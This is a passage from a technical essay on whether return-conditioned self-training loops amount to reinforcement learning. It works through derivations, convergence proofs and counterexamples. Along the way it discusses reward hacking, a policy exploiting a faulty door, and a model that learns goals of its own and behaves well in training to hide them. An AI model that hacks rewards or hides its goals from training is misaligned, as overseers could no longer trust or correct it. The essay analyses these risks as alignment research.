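where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(τ) = λ log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + λ log Z. When we put this into the first formula, π₀ cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \log Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term λ log Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so J is highest when π equals π*. When λ = 1, π* is Marks's exponential rule. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same optimum and interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

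A return-conditioned model can reach this policy without reinforcement learning. A program draws a return R with probability proportional to p(R)e^R, where p(R) is the share of rollouts with that return, and gives R to the model as the command. The model then has probability π₀(τ)/p(R) of producing any given rollout τ that earns R. When the two probabilities are multiplied, p(R) cancels, so the overall probability of τ is proportional to π₀(τ)e^R.

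This works for whole rollouts, but it can go wrong when chance affects the outcome. In a comment on the post, Tomek Korbak, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, pointed out that an agent built this way is too optimistic, because it acts as though chance events will turn out in its favour. Suppose one action pays 3 coins for certain, and another pays 10 coins one time in ten and otherwise nothing. If the original model chooses them equally often, the exponential rule makes the gamble about 110 times as likely as the certain 3 coins, although the gamble pays only 1 coin on average. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the same penalty would mostly choose the 3 coins, because training can change the agent's choices but not the odds.

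The link to the KL penalty doesn't make the exponential rule much safer. In the example with the faulty door, a policy that always used the door would have a KL divergence of about 21, the logarithm of a billion. With λ = 1, that penalty is smaller than the extra reward of 47 coins, so it wouldn't prevent the policy from using the door. In course notes for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, Lambert explains that a strong penalty barely changes the original model, while a weak one concentrates the policy on the outputs with the highest reward. He adds that some current reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers uses no KL penalty at all, so the equivalence doesn't cover it. More generally, *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* argues that when the original model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, a KL penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced reinforcement learning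 agent.

### Predicting good text and steering towards it

Charlie Steiner made a related argument about language models in December 2022. Developers can apply return conditioning to text by putting a human rating before each training text and later prompting the model with a high rating. Steiner thinks a model trained this way learns a distribution of possible human responses, whereas RLHF trains a model to steer text towards whatever raters favour.

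The two methods differ in how varied their outputs are. Suppose three answers to a question are all good, but raters slightly prefer one of them. RLHF with a weak penalty will tend to produce that one every time. A model asked for a good answer will keep producing all three, about as often as people do. Steiner rightly restricts this contrast to weak penalties since, as the derivation above shows, RLHF with a strong penalty also aims at a distribution close to the original. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* supports the restricted claim. With a weak penalty, the target distribution itself tends to lose variety, so even perfect training wouldn't preserve it. Marks's exponential rule has the same kind of target, so the advantage Steiner describes applies to moderate commands rather than to conditioning in general.

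Steiner also likes that a user can ask for a high rating that people regularly achieve. The model is then less likely to produce the answers that best exploit raters' biases. But a conditioned model still exploits those biases to some degree, and more so as the requested rating becomes more extreme. Steiner thinks the danger lies in the highest-scoring policies, whether RLHF or conditioning finds them. The loop in Marks's post avoids extreme commands by asking at each stage for only a little more than the usual return. Steiner recommends the post for that reason but has the same reservation about it, since many moderate steps can lead to the same policies as one extreme command.

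Steiner says conditioning gives the model a harder problem than RLHF does, so performance tends to be worse. Steiner is also less sure about the benefits of conditioning for agents that act in the real world, where varied outputs seem less important than they are for text.

### Goal agnosticism

Marks and Steiner assume that a model that predicts goal-directed behaviour needn't have goals itself. The forum writer porby defends a version of this assumption in *FAQ* (2023) under the name "goal agnosticism". A goal-agnostic system has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input. It must also be extraordinarily unlikely to act like a dangerous goal-seeking agent when someone samples its behaviour at random. It can still imitate such an agent if a user asks.

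porby expects training on varied data to produce systems like this. Suppose a network learns to predict both ordinary chess players and players of antichess, who try to lose their pieces. If a tendency to lose pieces spreads into its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training corrects them. The network therefore has to make each goal depend on the game. As the data grow to include millions of people and programs with different aims, hardly any goal could apply everywhere without making some predictions worse. porby treats a reward label in the same way, as one more input that helps the model work out which behaviour to predict.

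The argument also covers models that might plan ahead by making a slightly wrong prediction now to make later predictions easier. Prediction training scores each output separately. If the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, a model that predicts exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.611. If it shifts them to 60% and 40%, its loss rises to 0.632, and training pushes it back. The shift can't make later words easier to predict, because the text is already fixed. porby contrasts this with reinforcement learning that rewards the number of correct predictions over a whole episode, where a worse prediction early on could increase the total.

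In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) similarly think that careful conditioning of predictive models is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from language models. Their case also relies on the model choosing each output because it is the best prediction available, rather than because it makes later predictions easier.

porby doesn't conclude that goal-agnostic systems are safe to use in any way people like. In fact, porby specifically advises against using one as a maximiser, a satisficer or a quantiliser when the target is badly specified. On this point porby is more cautious than Marks, whose preferred rule is a quantiliser.

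### Where imitation can fail without a loop

Marks lists several ways the argument could fail even if all the data came from people. The model might do something new in a situation unlike its training data. One commenter gave the example of a robot that accidentally drifts close to a vase. People always kept away from the vase, so the robot has no data on what to do next. Marks replies in the post that the image generator DALL-E 2 still produces normal-looking pictures from gibberish prompts, but considers this only weak evidence. Another commenter noted that a series of actions that each look human can add up to a plan that no person would follow.

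How the model imitates people also matters. Marks imagines a model that predicts human behaviour by planning three steps ahead. If it started planning four steps ahead, its behaviour might change only a little, but in a direction that people find hard to anticipate. And some bad behaviour may be so close to good behaviour that a small error would produce it. Finally, a model could learn goals of its own and behave well in training to hide them. Marks accepts that generative training doesn't solve this problem, but porby thinks prediction makes it unlikely, since training would correct such goals long before the model could hide them.

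### Where the loop's data come from

The loop may violate a different premise, that the data come from a source other than the model. The environment still determines what each action leads to, but the model chooses the actions. Korbak pointed out that improvement depends on the environment and its rewards. If the model also simulated these and trained on the results, the updates would cancel out on average.

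Accurate prediction is much less reassuring when the model predicts itself. Training on human records corrects a model that strays from what people do, but when the records come from the model, whatever it already does counts as accurate, whether or not people would do it. The loop therefore stalls without relabelling. With relabelling, a high command shifts the model towards whatever earned high returns. A comment on *Decision transformer tool AIs are secret agent AIs* similarly argues that a model trained on fixed data mostly has to cover all the possibilities, while repeated training on its own reinforced samples can reduce variety in favour of quality and make it more goal-directed.

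The limits on a single round also weaken with repetition. Suppose the model learns each round's rollouts perfectly and forgets the older ones. If each round weights rollouts with return r by a factor of e^r, the total factor after n rounds is e^(nr). A KL penalty with λ = 1/n would produce the same policy, so ten rounds make the penalty ten times weaker. Under the percentile rule, two rounds that each keep the top 5% leave the top 0.25% of the original behaviour, and after five rounds the model samples from roughly the best three-millionth of it. Ordinary KL-penalised training with a fixed reference model doesn't have this problem.

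Marks recognises that an agent left in the loop for long enough could come to treat broken vases, reward hacking and deception as both normal and highly rewarded. But the suggestion of keeping half of the data human may not help much. If people earn 2 or 3 coins in the two-room game and the model earns 5, the top 5% of the combined data contains no human rollouts. The human half would still affect how the model behaves under lower commands, but a high command would select the model's own behaviour. The Online Decision Transformer's buffer eventually drops all the original rollouts.

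porby's argument comes with a condition that matters here. A predictor that plays a deceptive character should remain easy to inspect, porby writes, "so long as that’s not fed back into the weights." The loop feeds the model's behaviour back into its weights by design. porby also considers a new predictor trained on the outputs of another that had been asked for strong chess moves, and thinks it would probably remain goal-agnostic if the training data covered many other subjects as well. A loop that practises one task under one high command is a much narrower case. On the hopper, after practice like this, the reward label no longer did much to determine which behaviour the model produced.

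Hubinger and colleagues consider it a major risk that predictive models may end up predicting the output of other AI systems, and they recommend conditioning the models on human authors instead. In the loop, the model predicts the output of an AI system in every new record. This need not be dangerous while that system's behaviour stays close to that of the people it learned from, but the prediction objective won't keep it close.

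### Marks's later view

Marks has since returned to the idea that further training can be a kind of conditioning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that later training mainly selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They think the strictest version of this view is somewhat too strong. In that version, fine-tuning only changes the probability the model assigns to each character, and the result is still a pure predictor.

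In one of their tests, the model reads text in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually prefers and one that it usually avoids, and has to predict how the coin landed. The original predictive model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. After further training, Claude favoured the side that led to the preferred task, and in one case predicted "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. A calibrated predictor shouldn't have this bias. But Claude's training directly reinforced good responses, so we can't infer from the test whether a loop of relabelled prediction would have the same effect.

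Marks and colleagues expect that much more training of this kind could give a model goals that don't belong to any character it simulates. But they hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when developers expanded such training considerably.

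## The case that the loop is reinforcement learning under another name

Steiner (2022), in *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar*, contrasted RLHF, which trains a model to steer text, with conditioning, which trains it to predict. A commenter doubted that the difference was real, arguing that imitating good examples, conditioning on a rating and running PPO all optimise a policy, and that nobody had shown why only one of them should produce an "agent". The commenter described even the basic training of a language model as behavioural cloning, with the internet as the expert.

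Steiner objected to that last comparison. If the environment only records the output, we can describe any system as an agent whose goal was to produce that output, so we learn nothing from the description. This seems right, but it doesn't defend the contrast between two kinds of fine-tuning, which the commenter had challenged with an example. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated outputs, and the model's own outputs lost so much variety that people wrongly blamed RLHF. Steiner suggested that fine-tuning a model on ratings of its own outputs might amount to a step of reinforcement learning. The commenter saw no particular reason to think so, and OpenAI had released too few details to settle the case. There is now a proof of something close to Steiner's suggestion, at least for an idealised version of the training.

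### Training on successes

The simplest loop has only two outcomes, success and failure. The policy acts, a program discards the failed rollouts, and the model learns to predict the actions in the successful ones. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Daniel Russo calls this success conditioning. A return-conditioned model trained on both the successes and the failures, then given the command "succeed", would follow the same policy if it fitted the data perfectly.

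Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips. It leaves by the front door 80 times and arrives on time on 24. It leaves by the back door 20 times and arrives on time on 12. A third of the 36 on-time trips used the back door, so a model that imitates them will use the back door a third of the time instead of a fifth. Its on-time rate rises from 36% to 40%.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write π₀ for the old policy, Q(s, a) for its chance of success after action a in situation s, and V(s) for its chance of success from s before it has chosen an action. The new policy is

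$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = P(a \mid s, \text{success}) = \frac{P(a \mid s)\,P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

For the back door, this is 0.2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.36, or one third. The calculation uses Brandfonbrener and colleagues' formula with "success" as the command. Actions with a better than average chance of success become more likely and the others less likely, although the program never estimates Q or V.

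Russo extends this to graded rewards by scaling every return to lie between 0 and 1 and treating it as a probability. A rollout with a scaled return of 0.7 gets the label "success" 70% of the time. The success rate then equals the average scaled return, so the same results apply.

This kind of labelling also avoids favouring a gamble just because it occasionally pays off well. The exponential rule from Marks's post gave much more weight to a one-in-ten chance of 10 coins than to a certain 3 coins. If we instead divide those returns by 10 to get the probability of a success label, the certain coins count as a success 30% of the time and the gamble 10% of the time. A policy that started out indifferent would then choose the certain coins three times as often as the gamble. Loops that define success as a return above some threshold lack this protection against favouring lucky gambles.

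### How much one round gains

The gain depends on how much the choice of action matters. Russo measures this with a quantity called action-influence, which is the variance of Q across the old policy's actions, divided by the square of V:

$$I(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi_0}\left[Q(s,a)\right]}{V(s)^2}$$

For the robot, it is 0.0144 ÷ 0.1296, or one ninth. The rise from 36% to 40% is also one ninth of the original rate. To see why, take the average of Q under the new policy and subtract the old success rate:

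$$\sum_a \pi_+(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) - V(s) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Q^2]}{V(s)} - V(s) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}[Q]}{V(s)}$$

Dividing by V(s) gives the action-influence, which is the relative gain from choosing one action with the new policy and then going back to the old one.

The distance that the policy moves is the same number again, if we measure it by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi_+ \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \frac{\left(\pi_+(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\right)^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

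The robot's two doors contribute 0.022 and 0.089, which add up to one ninth.

A variance can't be negative, so using the new policy for one action and the old one afterwards never lowers the chance of success from any situation. For the same reason, using the new policy for the second action too can't lower it, and the same holds for each later action. An exact update therefore never lowers the success rate. The relative gain from any situation is at least the action-influence there, and it can be larger because later choices improve as well.

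Many reinforcement learning updates don't have this guarantee and can take a policy into situations that the old data hardly cover, where it performs badly. Success conditioning tends to fail by hardly changing the policy. Russo illustrates this with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms to pull. One arm succeeds with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and the old policy pulls each half the time. After one round, the new policy pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time. Its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, only 1% of the way to the 0.505 it would get by always pulling the better arm.

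The action-influence of that choice is 0.0001, but small influences can add up over a long rollout. If an answer had 500 words and the choice of each had this much influence, the gain would be 5% of the original success rate, by a first-order estimate that ignores any change in how often the policy reaches each situation.

Because the gain and the movement are equal to first order, developers could estimate the improvement without running the new model, by comparing the old and new models' probabilities along the successful rollouts they already have. Russo leaves open how well this works in realistic training. The equality holds for an exact update, but a badly fitted network can move a long way without improving.

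### A trust region with an automatic limit

Trust-region methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that improve a policy while limiting how far it can move in one step. TRPO is one of them, and PPO is a widely used approximation to it. They maximise the first-order estimate of the gain, L(π), subject to a limit on the change. Russo proves that success conditioning solves a problem of this type exactly:

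$$\max_\pi L(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid s)\right) \le \sum_s d^+(s)\,I(s)$$

Here d⁺(s) is the average number of times a successful rollout passes through situation s. The right side is the total action-influence, so the data determine the limit in success conditioning, whereas a person chooses it in TRPO.

The proof is short. Let u = π/π₀ − 1 be the relative change in an action's probability, and let v = Q/V − 1 be its relative advantage over the average action. If we average over situations in proportion to d⁺ and over actions in proportion to π₀, then L is a constant times the average of uv. The limit requires the average of u² to be no larger than the average of v². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

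$$\overline{uv} \;\le\; \sqrt{\overline{u^2}\;\overline{v^2}} \;\le\; \overline{v^2}$$

and both sides are equal when u = v. Setting u equal to v gives π = π₀Q/V, which is the success-conditioning update.

I wouldn't put too much weight on this equivalence by itself.

A theorist who can choose the distance measure and the size of the limit can present many updates as the solution to some optimisation problem. Neither the guarantee against getting worse nor the link to policy gradients depends on those choices.

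### The same direction as a policy gradient

REINFORCE is a basic policy-gradient method. It makes the actions in a rollout more likely in proportion to the reward that the rollout earned. Let ρ be the policy's success rate, and let R be 1 for a successful rollout and 0 for a failed one. The direction that raises the success rate fastest is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right] = \rho\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\;\middle|\; R = 1\right]$$

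The second equality holds because failed rollouts contribute nothing to the average. The expectation on the right is the direction in which the weights first move when a model imitates its own successful rollouts. Russo concludes that the first step of imitation and a step of REINFORCE differ only in length.

We can check this with the delivery robot. Suppose a single weight controls the probability of choosing the back door. At the old policy, each record of a back-door trip pushes the weight up by 0.8, and each record of a front-door trip pushes it down by 0.2. Over all 100 trips, the pushes cancel, since 20 × 0.8 equals 80 × 0.2, which is why the loop without relabelling stalled. If the program discards the failures, the total over the remaining 36 trips is 12 × 0.8 − 24 × 0.2 = 4.8, so self-imitation becomes a policy gradient update that makes the back door more likely.

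The match is exact only for the first step after the program collects new rollouts. If it collects new ones after every step, the loop is REINFORCE with a different step size. If it takes many steps on the same rollouts, the later steps move the model towards the fixed target π₊ and no longer follow the gradient for the current policy. Practical loops usually take many steps between collections, because collecting new rollouts takes a lot of time or compute.

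A loop that trains only on fresh successes is a policy-gradient method, which weakens Marks's hope that the loop would do less damage to safety than a policy gradient. If its test of success wrongly accepts a reward hack, the loop makes that hack more likely, just as REINFORCE would. But this doesn't show that either method produces a model that cares about reward. The commenter's point applies here too, since we can't infer what a model is like inside from the name of its training method.

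### Reward-weighted regression

The update is much older than the name "success conditioning". In 1997, Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton applied expectation-maximisation to reinforcement learning. This is a statistical method that alternates between reweighting data and refitting a model. Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal used reward-weighted regression to control robots in 2007. Its update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \sum_a n(a)\,Q(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

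where n(a) is the number of times the old policy took action a in situation s. The model still learns to predict recorded actions, but actions with a higher expected return count for more. In the robot example, 80 front-door trips with a weight of 0.3 count as 24, and 20 back-door trips with a weight of 0.6 count as 12. These are the same numbers that we got by discarding the failures.

Miroslav Štrupl and others proved in a 2021 paper that reward-weighted regression converges to an optimal policy. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) explains that the proof assumes that all rewards are positive and that the starting policy gives every action some probability. The proof also shows that the remaining gap to the optimum eventually shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round, but not how many rounds it takes to reach that stage.

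In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) treat the Decision Transformer as roughly one round of upside-down reinforcement learning, and the Online Decision Transformer as a version that adds an entropy bonus. They prove that repeated rounds converge to optimal policies in deterministic environments and, under further conditions, that the policies stay close to optimal when the environment is slightly random. The analysis covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and leaves out errors from limited data and imperfect networks.

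### Many rounds

Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning reaches the best policy. Brun and Sun proved that the policy's success rate, or its expected return if rewards are graded, converges to the best that any policy can achieve using only actions to which the starting policy gives nonzero probability. An action that starts at zero probability stays there, as it does in a single round.

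In the two-room game, the result depends on whether the policy remembers which door it opened first. If it does, and it copies the hundred players perfectly, it never follows red with blue, so repeated updates lead it to blue-blue and 3 coins. If it instead sees only the room it is in and starts by picking each door half the time, then after one exact update it always chooses blue in the second room and chooses red in the first room 70% of the time, for an average of 4.4 coins. Further rounds bring it as close as we like to red-blue and 5 coins.

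The bandit shows how slow the process can be. Each round multiplies the odds of pulling the better arm by 0.505 ÷ 0.495, or about 1.0202. Starting from even odds, the policy develops like this:

| Rounds | Probability of the better arm | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 55 | 75% | 50% |
| 110 | 90% | 80% |
| 230 | 99% | 98% |

For one-step problems like this, Brun and Sun prove that the policy comes within ε of the best achievable reward once the number of rounds k satisfies

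$$k \ge \min\left\{\frac{\log\left(\frac{1-D}{D\varepsilon}\right)}{\log E},\; \frac{\log(1/D)}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

D is the probability that the starting policy gives to the best actions, and E is the best reward divided by the second best. The first expression grows slowly as we ask for more precision, but it becomes very large when the second-best action is almost as good as the best. The second expression doesn't depend on the second-best action. For the bandit to come within 0.0001 of the best rate, the first expression gives 461 rounds and the second about 6,900. The bandit actually needs 230 rounds, so the first bound is about twice the true figure.

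Longer tasks are harder because the value of an early action depends on what the policy does later. An action that leads to high reward only when followed by skilful play may look bad at first. The early rounds then make it less likely, and its probability has to recover once later play improves. For discounted problems, where later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun bound the number of rounds by a constant times (1/ε)^p, where p depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily large.

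This guarantee can be weak. Suppose each further step into the future reduces the weight of a reward by 10%, and that in every situation the starting policy has some action worth at least half of the maximum possible value. Brun and Sun's general formula then gives an exponent of about 98, so halving the permitted error multiplies the bound by 2^98. This is a worst-case limit, and they note that the method may converge much faster on typical problems. But the proof doesn't show that a practical number of rounds will be enough.

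Other algorithms have much better guarantees when the rewards and the workings of the environment are known. In a one-step problem, for example, a program that knows the rewards can choose the best action directly. Brun and Sun see the loop's slowness partly as an advantage, because the policy changes gradually and keeps some variety.

The speed also depends on where the reward scale starts. Suppose the organisers of the two-room game give every player an extra 100 coins at the end. Once the policy always picks blue in the second room, each round then multiplies the odds of opening with red by only 105/103, instead of 5/3, although the best play hasn't changed.

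### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees describe an exact update, and a trained network only approximates it. Russo gives a bound on the resulting error:

$$\left|\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_+)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{M\Delta}{2}}$$

Here π̂ is the trained model, and Δ is how far its prediction loss on successful rollouts is above the lowest possible loss. M is large if successful rollouts often passed through situations that the new policy rarely reaches. In text generation, where each step only adds a word to the text so far, M is 1.

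When the expected gain is small, the bound requires a very low excess loss. M is also 1 for the bandit, where one round gains 0.00005, so the theorem guarantees improvement only if the model's excess loss is below five billionths. For the robot, which gains four percentage points, the threshold is 0.0032. A model with a larger excess loss may still improve.

An exact update also requires unlimited rollouts. Suppose each round refits the bandit policy to only twenty new successes. By chance, one arm will eventually supply all twenty, and the policy will never pull the other arm again. Geneticists use the same mathematics to describe a slightly advantageous gene in a small population. Their standard approximation puts the policy's chance of ending up with the worse arm at about 40%, or about 12% with a hundred successes per round.

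Success conditioning can't recover from this on its own, because it never forces the policy to explore. Loops need another source of variety, such as the entropy floor in the Online Decision Transformer. Russo suggests adding exploration during rollout collection, so that the policy that gathers the data differs from the one the model is meant to become.

Stored rollouts also make the guarantee less useful, because it compares the new policy with whatever produced the training data. If a buffer contains rollouts from many earlier versions of the model, the new policy can beat the mixture of those versions and still be worse than the latest one. The model also has to condition on the rollout's history, since earlier actions contain information about which version was acting.

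The chi-squared limit restricts shifts toward rare actions much more than shifts toward common ones. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Moving all the probability to one of the common actions produces a divergence of about 1, while moving it all to the rare action produces a divergence of 49. TRPO's limit has the opposite bias and never lets the policy drop an action completely. Success conditioning can therefore narrow a policy to one familiar action fairly easily, which fits the commenter's observation that imitating highly rated outputs can reduce variety.

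Russo also compares the chi-squared limit with a limit on the KL divergence from the old policy, the measure that RLHF penalises. If an action has a small probability δ under the old policy and the limit is c, its probability can rise to about √(cδ) under the chi-squared limit and roughly c/log(1/δ) under the KL limit, which is much larger for very rare actions. With a limit of 1, a one-in-a-million action can reach about 0.1% under the chi-squared limit and nearly 10% under the KL limit.

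But in success conditioning, the limit grows with the action-influence. The update can multiply an action's probability by up to 1/V, where V is the policy's current success rate. If the policy already succeeds half the time, a one-in-a-million action that always succeeds can only become twice as common in one round. If the policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the same action rises to one in a hundred. One round can therefore change the policy much more abruptly when successes are rare than when the policy already works well.

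## The case that relabelled training does not reliably improve a policy

The guarantees for success conditioning apply to a loop that discards its failures. A pure relabelling loop keeps every rollout and treats each one as a correct example of how to get its return. Sceptics think this goes wrong when chance affects the return, because a model that imitates a lucky rollout can repeat its actions without getting the same return.

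### Copying lucky bets

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a three-action game. The safe action always pays 1. A small bet pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its heavy losses. A large bet averages −5. The data come from a policy that picks each action a third of the time, so the average return is about −2.2.

Suppose the data contain 300 rollouts and a user commands a return of 1. About 100 rollouts earned 1 by taking the safe action, and about 50 by winning the small bet. A third of the rollouts labelled 1 contain the bet, so the model bets a third of the time and gets an average return of −0.17. More data wouldn't help, because the roughly 50 rollouts in which the bet lost have a different label and so don't make the model less likely to bet when the command is 1.

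The model has still improved a lot on the −2.2 in its data, but it is far from the 1 it could get by always playing safe. The sceptics' case is stronger for higher commands. If the large bet occasionally pays a jackpot that the other actions can't match, a command for the jackpot makes the model choose that bet every time and average −5, which is worse than the data.

Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned model can meet a command every time only if learning that a rollout met the command reveals nothing more about how the environment responded to the actions. The small bet violates this condition, because learning that it earned 1 also reveals that it won.

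Their remedy, ESPER, changes the labels. One network sorts rollouts into groups, and a second predicts what the environment will do next. Training pushes the first network towards groups that indicate which actions the policy tends to take but don't help the second network predict chance events. Each rollout's label is then the average return of its group. In the gambling game, all the small bets can end up in one group with the label −2.5, whether they won or lost.

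Paster and colleagues compared this with an ordinary Decision Transformer and with CQL, a reinforcement learning method that learns cautious value estimates from recorded data. The best possible average on each task is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

In Paster and colleagues' Connect Four experiment, the opponent played perfectly except that it sometimes failed to block the rightmost column. Half of the data came from a strong player and half from one who always played that column. Both kinds of play produced wins, and a return-conditioned model learned from both. When they replaced the transformer with a simpler network, the return-conditioned model's score fell to 0.24, while ESPER's stayed at 0.99. In a shortened version of the number puzzle 2048,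 using twenty times as much data didn't improve the return-conditioned model.

This weakness is hard to see on the usual benchmarks because simulated robots and Atari games are almost deterministic. The Online Decision Transformer's results on simulated robots are therefore little evidence of how well its loop works when returns depend on luck.

### When one round works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues worked out how much randomness a single round can tolerate. Let ε be the largest chance that an action has anything other than its usual result, and let c be the share of recorded rollouts that earned the commanded return. In a task with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the achieved return J falls short of the commanded return f by at most

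$$f - J \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{c} + 2\right)H^2$$

The command also has to fall by exactly the reward received at each step, as it does in the Decision Transformer.

In a task with ten steps where one action in a thousand has an unusual result, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10 if a tenth of the rollouts earned the commanded return. If only one rollout in a thousand earned it, the bound rises to about 100 and is useless. A nearly deterministic task is therefore not enough to guarantee a small shortfall, because when the commanded return is rare, the few rollouts that earned it may all have been lucky.

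Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions that appear equally often in the data. In one version, the first action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the second gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. Only the second action ever earns 1, so the model always chooses it when commanded to get a return of 1. The average return drops from 0.5 in the data to 0.01. A command of 0.99 would have made the model choose the better action, but the user would have to know to ask for that return.

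In another example, no command produces the best policy. A good action gives a return of 1 with a probability of 99%, but the recorded policy took it only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, it took a bad action that gives a return of 1 with a probability of 1%. The two actions produce equally many rollouts with a return of 1, so a model commanded to get that return chooses each action half the time. Its average return is 0.5, a large improvement on the recorded policy's 0.02 but well below the best policy's 0.99.

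Poor coverage can cause failure even when the environment has no randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving around a plane, with a reward of 1 in a central goal area and −1 in a ring around it. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards one corner. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few, if any, had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to get one. They did well when the reward rose smoothly towards the goal.

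A loop can improve coverage by producing new rollouts, but it doesn't remove the luck from their labels.

### A loop that makes a perfect policy worse

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* gives a counterexample for repeated rounds of training. Its authors include Schmidhuber and Srivastava, who developed the method.

The environment has two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. Every episode starts in state 0 and lasts one step. Each action leads to the state with the same number with probability p, and to the other state otherwise. The command names the state to reach, and the program commands each state half the time. When p is above one half, the best policy takes the action with the same number as the commanded state, and it succeeds with probability p.

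Suppose p is 0.6 and the model already follows the best policy. In 500 of 1,000 episodes, the command is 0 and the model takes action 0. It reaches state 0 in 300 of these and state 1 in 200. In the other 500, it takes action 1 and reaches state 1 in 300 and state 0 in 200.

The program now relabels each episode with the state it reached. Of the 500 episodes labelled 0, 300 contain action 0 and 200 contain action 1. Relabelling has turned the 200 accidents into examples of how to reach state 0, so a model that fits these records will take action 0 only 60% of the time when it gets a command of 0.

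The success rate falls from 60% to 52%, and further rounds don't change it. A model that starts by choosing at random also reaches 52% after one round and stays there. In general, the loop ends with a success rate of

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

because the model picks the right action with probability p, and either action can reach the commanded state.

| p | Best policy | After the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
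| 0.60 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 98% |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The loss is greatest at p = 0.75. It disappears at 0.5, where the actions make no difference, and at 1, where the environment is deterministic. The 2022 paper confirmed the calculation in simulations with 10,000 episodes per round. The word "diverge" in its title is a little misleading, because in this example the loop settles almost immediately on the wrong policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same states and commands would be guaranteed to find the best policy.

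The same problem occurs in many other environments. The 2022 paper proves that the loop can't converge to the best policy if, with one step left, two goals share no best action and every action has some chance of reaching either goal. This applies when the goals are returns as well as when they are places, since the state can include the reward earned so far.

The failure comes partly from mixing episodes with different commands. In the example, a loop that commanded only state 1 would have no episodes aimed at state 0 to mislabel. The counterexample therefore refutes the claim that relabelling always improves a policy, but it doesn't show that a loop with only high commands would get stuck in the same way.

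### Deterministic and nearly deterministic environments

Štrupl and colleagues later studied when the loop does work. Their framework covers upside-down reinforcement learning, goal-conditioned supervised learning and the Online Decision Transformer by treating the command as part of the situation. For example, "room one, two steps left, 5 coins wanted" is a single situation. The model gets a reward of 1 if it has met the command when the steps run out and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is its probability of meeting the command.

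The three algorithms apply this framework differently. Goal-conditioned supervised learning fixes the number of steps. The Online Decision Transformer adds recent history and the reward so far to the situation, and trains only on stretches that run to the end of an episode. Upside-down reinforcement learning can also train on shorter stretches.

In a deterministic environment, a single round is enough if the starting policy gives every action some probability and the data are unlimited. If an action was once followed by the commanded result in the right number of steps, that result is still reachable after taking the action again. At every later step, the model again chooses only among actions that led to that result. This is why a single red-blue rollout was enough in the two-room game.

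Under these assumptions, further rounds can't improve the policy. The loop is useful in practice because data are limited. Random play in a long task may never produce a good rollout, while a partly trained model might.

The proof also uses "optimal" in a narrow sense. A model commanded to earn 2 coins counts as optimal if it earns exactly 2, even if it could have earned 5. Convergence to this kind of optimum leads to a high return only if someone commands a high return that the environment allows.

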